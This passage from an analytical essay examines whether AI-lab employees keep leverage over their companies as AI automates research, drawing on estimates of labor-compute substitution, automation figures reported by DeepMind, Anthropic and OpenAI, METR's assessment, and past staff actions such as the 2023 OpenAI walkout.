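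The loss also depends on σ. With 90% of tasks automated, a walkout by 95% of researchers cuts research work by 95% if σ is 0.3 but by only 45% if σ is 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, not from data on research, so it is little more than a placeholder.

A walkout would at first hurt a developer less than the table suggests, because the formula measures new research and the company could keep selling its existing models. The damage would grow as competitors released better ones. Employees therefore have the most leverage over their own company when it has several close competitors. If researchers at every company stopped work at once, AI progress would slow more, but no company would have to fear falling behind its competitors.

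### Can computing power replace researchers?

Developers also need compute to test ideas, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. How well experiments can make up for missing researchers depends on another elasticity, the one between research labor and research compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee:

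ln(research compute / researchers) = constant + elasticity · ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute a good substitute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate using the number of large experiments instead of the amount of compute. Because leading models have grown, testing an idea at close to full size takes far more compute than it used to, so the price of such a test has risen faster than wages. This second elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

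The estimates conflict because the companies' growing spending on compute looks like a response to a falling price in one version and a rising price in the other. The higher estimate is closer to the truth if researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, however large the leading models become, and the lower one is closer if experiments have to grow with the models.

The data are too weak for choosing between them. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the actual ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both elasticities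 could be wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each research team gets, then compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A public disagreement about Anthropic's productivity depends on the same elasticity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* presents a guess that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implies they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If researchers account for a third of research costs, the fivefold figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 2 and the 40-fold figure to about 0.7.

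A low elasticity protects researchers only while their work is scarcer than experiments. The next table shows how much research progress falls when research labor, human and AI together, drops by half, assuming labor and experiments have equal weight.

| Starting point | Elasticity close to 0 | Elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and experiments in balance | 50% | 27% |
| Ten times as much labor | 0% | 41% |

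If AI has made research labor plentiful and experiments are the bottleneck, losing half of the labor would not slow research. Even a walkout that removed 82% of it would leave more than the experiments require. A shortage of compute could therefore both slow AI progress and reduce the staff's leverage. Staff would still have leverage through work that AI cannot do, especially choosing which experiments to run, because good choices matter more when experiments are scarce.

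### How much of the research AI does

In late 2026, AI was carrying out much of the work at leading developers, but people still chose most of the goals. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

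DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident a few weeks later, calling self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgment in an interview. Faisal (2026) also points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. But AI agents at DeepMind now control some of its compute and decide which experiments to run with it, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026). The company has not disclosed how much compute the agents control.

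The 88% figure suggests that a complete walkout would stop most of DeepMind's coding. It doesn't show how many people would have to stay to keep the coding going, because a change that an engineer corrects in a minute counts as much as one that takes a day to correct.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labor at the company. People still mostly chose the goals, but Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

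OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the clearest figures on AI labor. Before June, the company's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. This ratio doesn't measure Q, because nobody knows how much of a researcher's day an agent's day replaces. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

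Outside evaluators have had only limited access. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

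These figures measure how much AI helps people, but the staff's leverage depends on what AI could do without them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this more directly by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

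Agents did far better in an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The two experiments are consistent if AI is already very good at pursuing a measurable goal but still poor at finding a promising idea.

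AI may be getting better at such choices too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favors AI because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, but this does not explain the improvement.

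Anthropic has better data. It has divided its research and development into 378 categories of tasks, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Outsiders could use those ratings to estimate the staff's withdrawal loss, but, as Tadepalli notes, the company has published only the totals.

### What employees have achieved

Staff at an AI company showed their power most strongly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board members left.

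The threat was credible because OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all of its staff, and because the staff had other jobs to go to. In the first table in this section, a walkout by 95% of researchers reduces research work by 95% when AI can do half of the tasks, but by 8% when it can do 99%. With AI that could do 99% of the tasks, the company could much more easily ignore the same letter from the same share of employees.

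The episode also shows that powerful employees may not restrain their company. The board was meant to oversee the chief executive, and the staff overturned its decision. Many had a financial reason to do so, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

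The letter may have made it easier for executives to speak out, but there is no evidence that it caused them to. It has not persuaded the government it addressed. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Both companies described only what they might do, so it is too early to credit the staff with changing policy.

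Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company could still use the models to automate research, so employees who won this concession could speed up their own replacement.

### Why staff may be a weak check

Employees of AI companies often own stock, so slowing the company down can cost them a lot of money. Automation could strengthen this incentive. If ten people did all the research tasks that AI could not, the company could afford to give each of them an enormous stake. It could also choose the ten most loyal people from a large staff. Anthropic expects that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which would leave few employees with enough leverage to object.

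A very small group of staff can coordinate more easily than 1,000 people, and its members would know how much depended on them. One determined person might be able to stop a project if no other person or AI could do the same work. This power would last only until AI learned the remaining tasks, and the company would have a strong reason to automate the work of anyone who used that power.

Refusing to work on a single dangerous project may achieve little, because a developer can move its resources elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The restriction made work on the most worrying model harder, but total research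 activity barely changed.

### Chips, power, customers and governments

A developer that no longer needed its staff would still need other companies. Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of the electricity grid among the factors that could hold AI back. The people who make chips and run power plants would therefore keep some leverage over developers after the developers' own researchers had lost theirs.

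Losing access to new chips could hurt a developer more than losing most of its researchers. If a developer started with as much computing power as its competitors but could buy no more chips, and theirs grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 40% as much as them after one year and 16% after two. Its existing chips would keep running, so this pressure would take time to work, as a walkout would, whereas a power cut would stop research immediately.

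Suppliers have little reason to use this leverage, since they earn money by selling to AI developers. Customers could leave, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, fund most of AI companies' spending. A boycott would therefore work mainly by scaring investors.

Governments are in a stronger position because they can order suppliers to stop selling, as the United States has done with exports of advanced chips to China. They can also deny permits for power plants and data centers. Governments would still have these powers if AI automated research, although one that relied on a developer for its defense might hesitate to use them.

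To use these powers well, a government would have to know what was happening inside the company, and employees are among the few people who can tell it. METR interviewed about 15 employees for its assessment of Anthropic, and the Axios report relied on what insiders believed about models the public had never seen. A company run by a handful of people and thousands of AI agents would have far fewer potential witnesses. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and they could keep watch even if most of the staff were gone.
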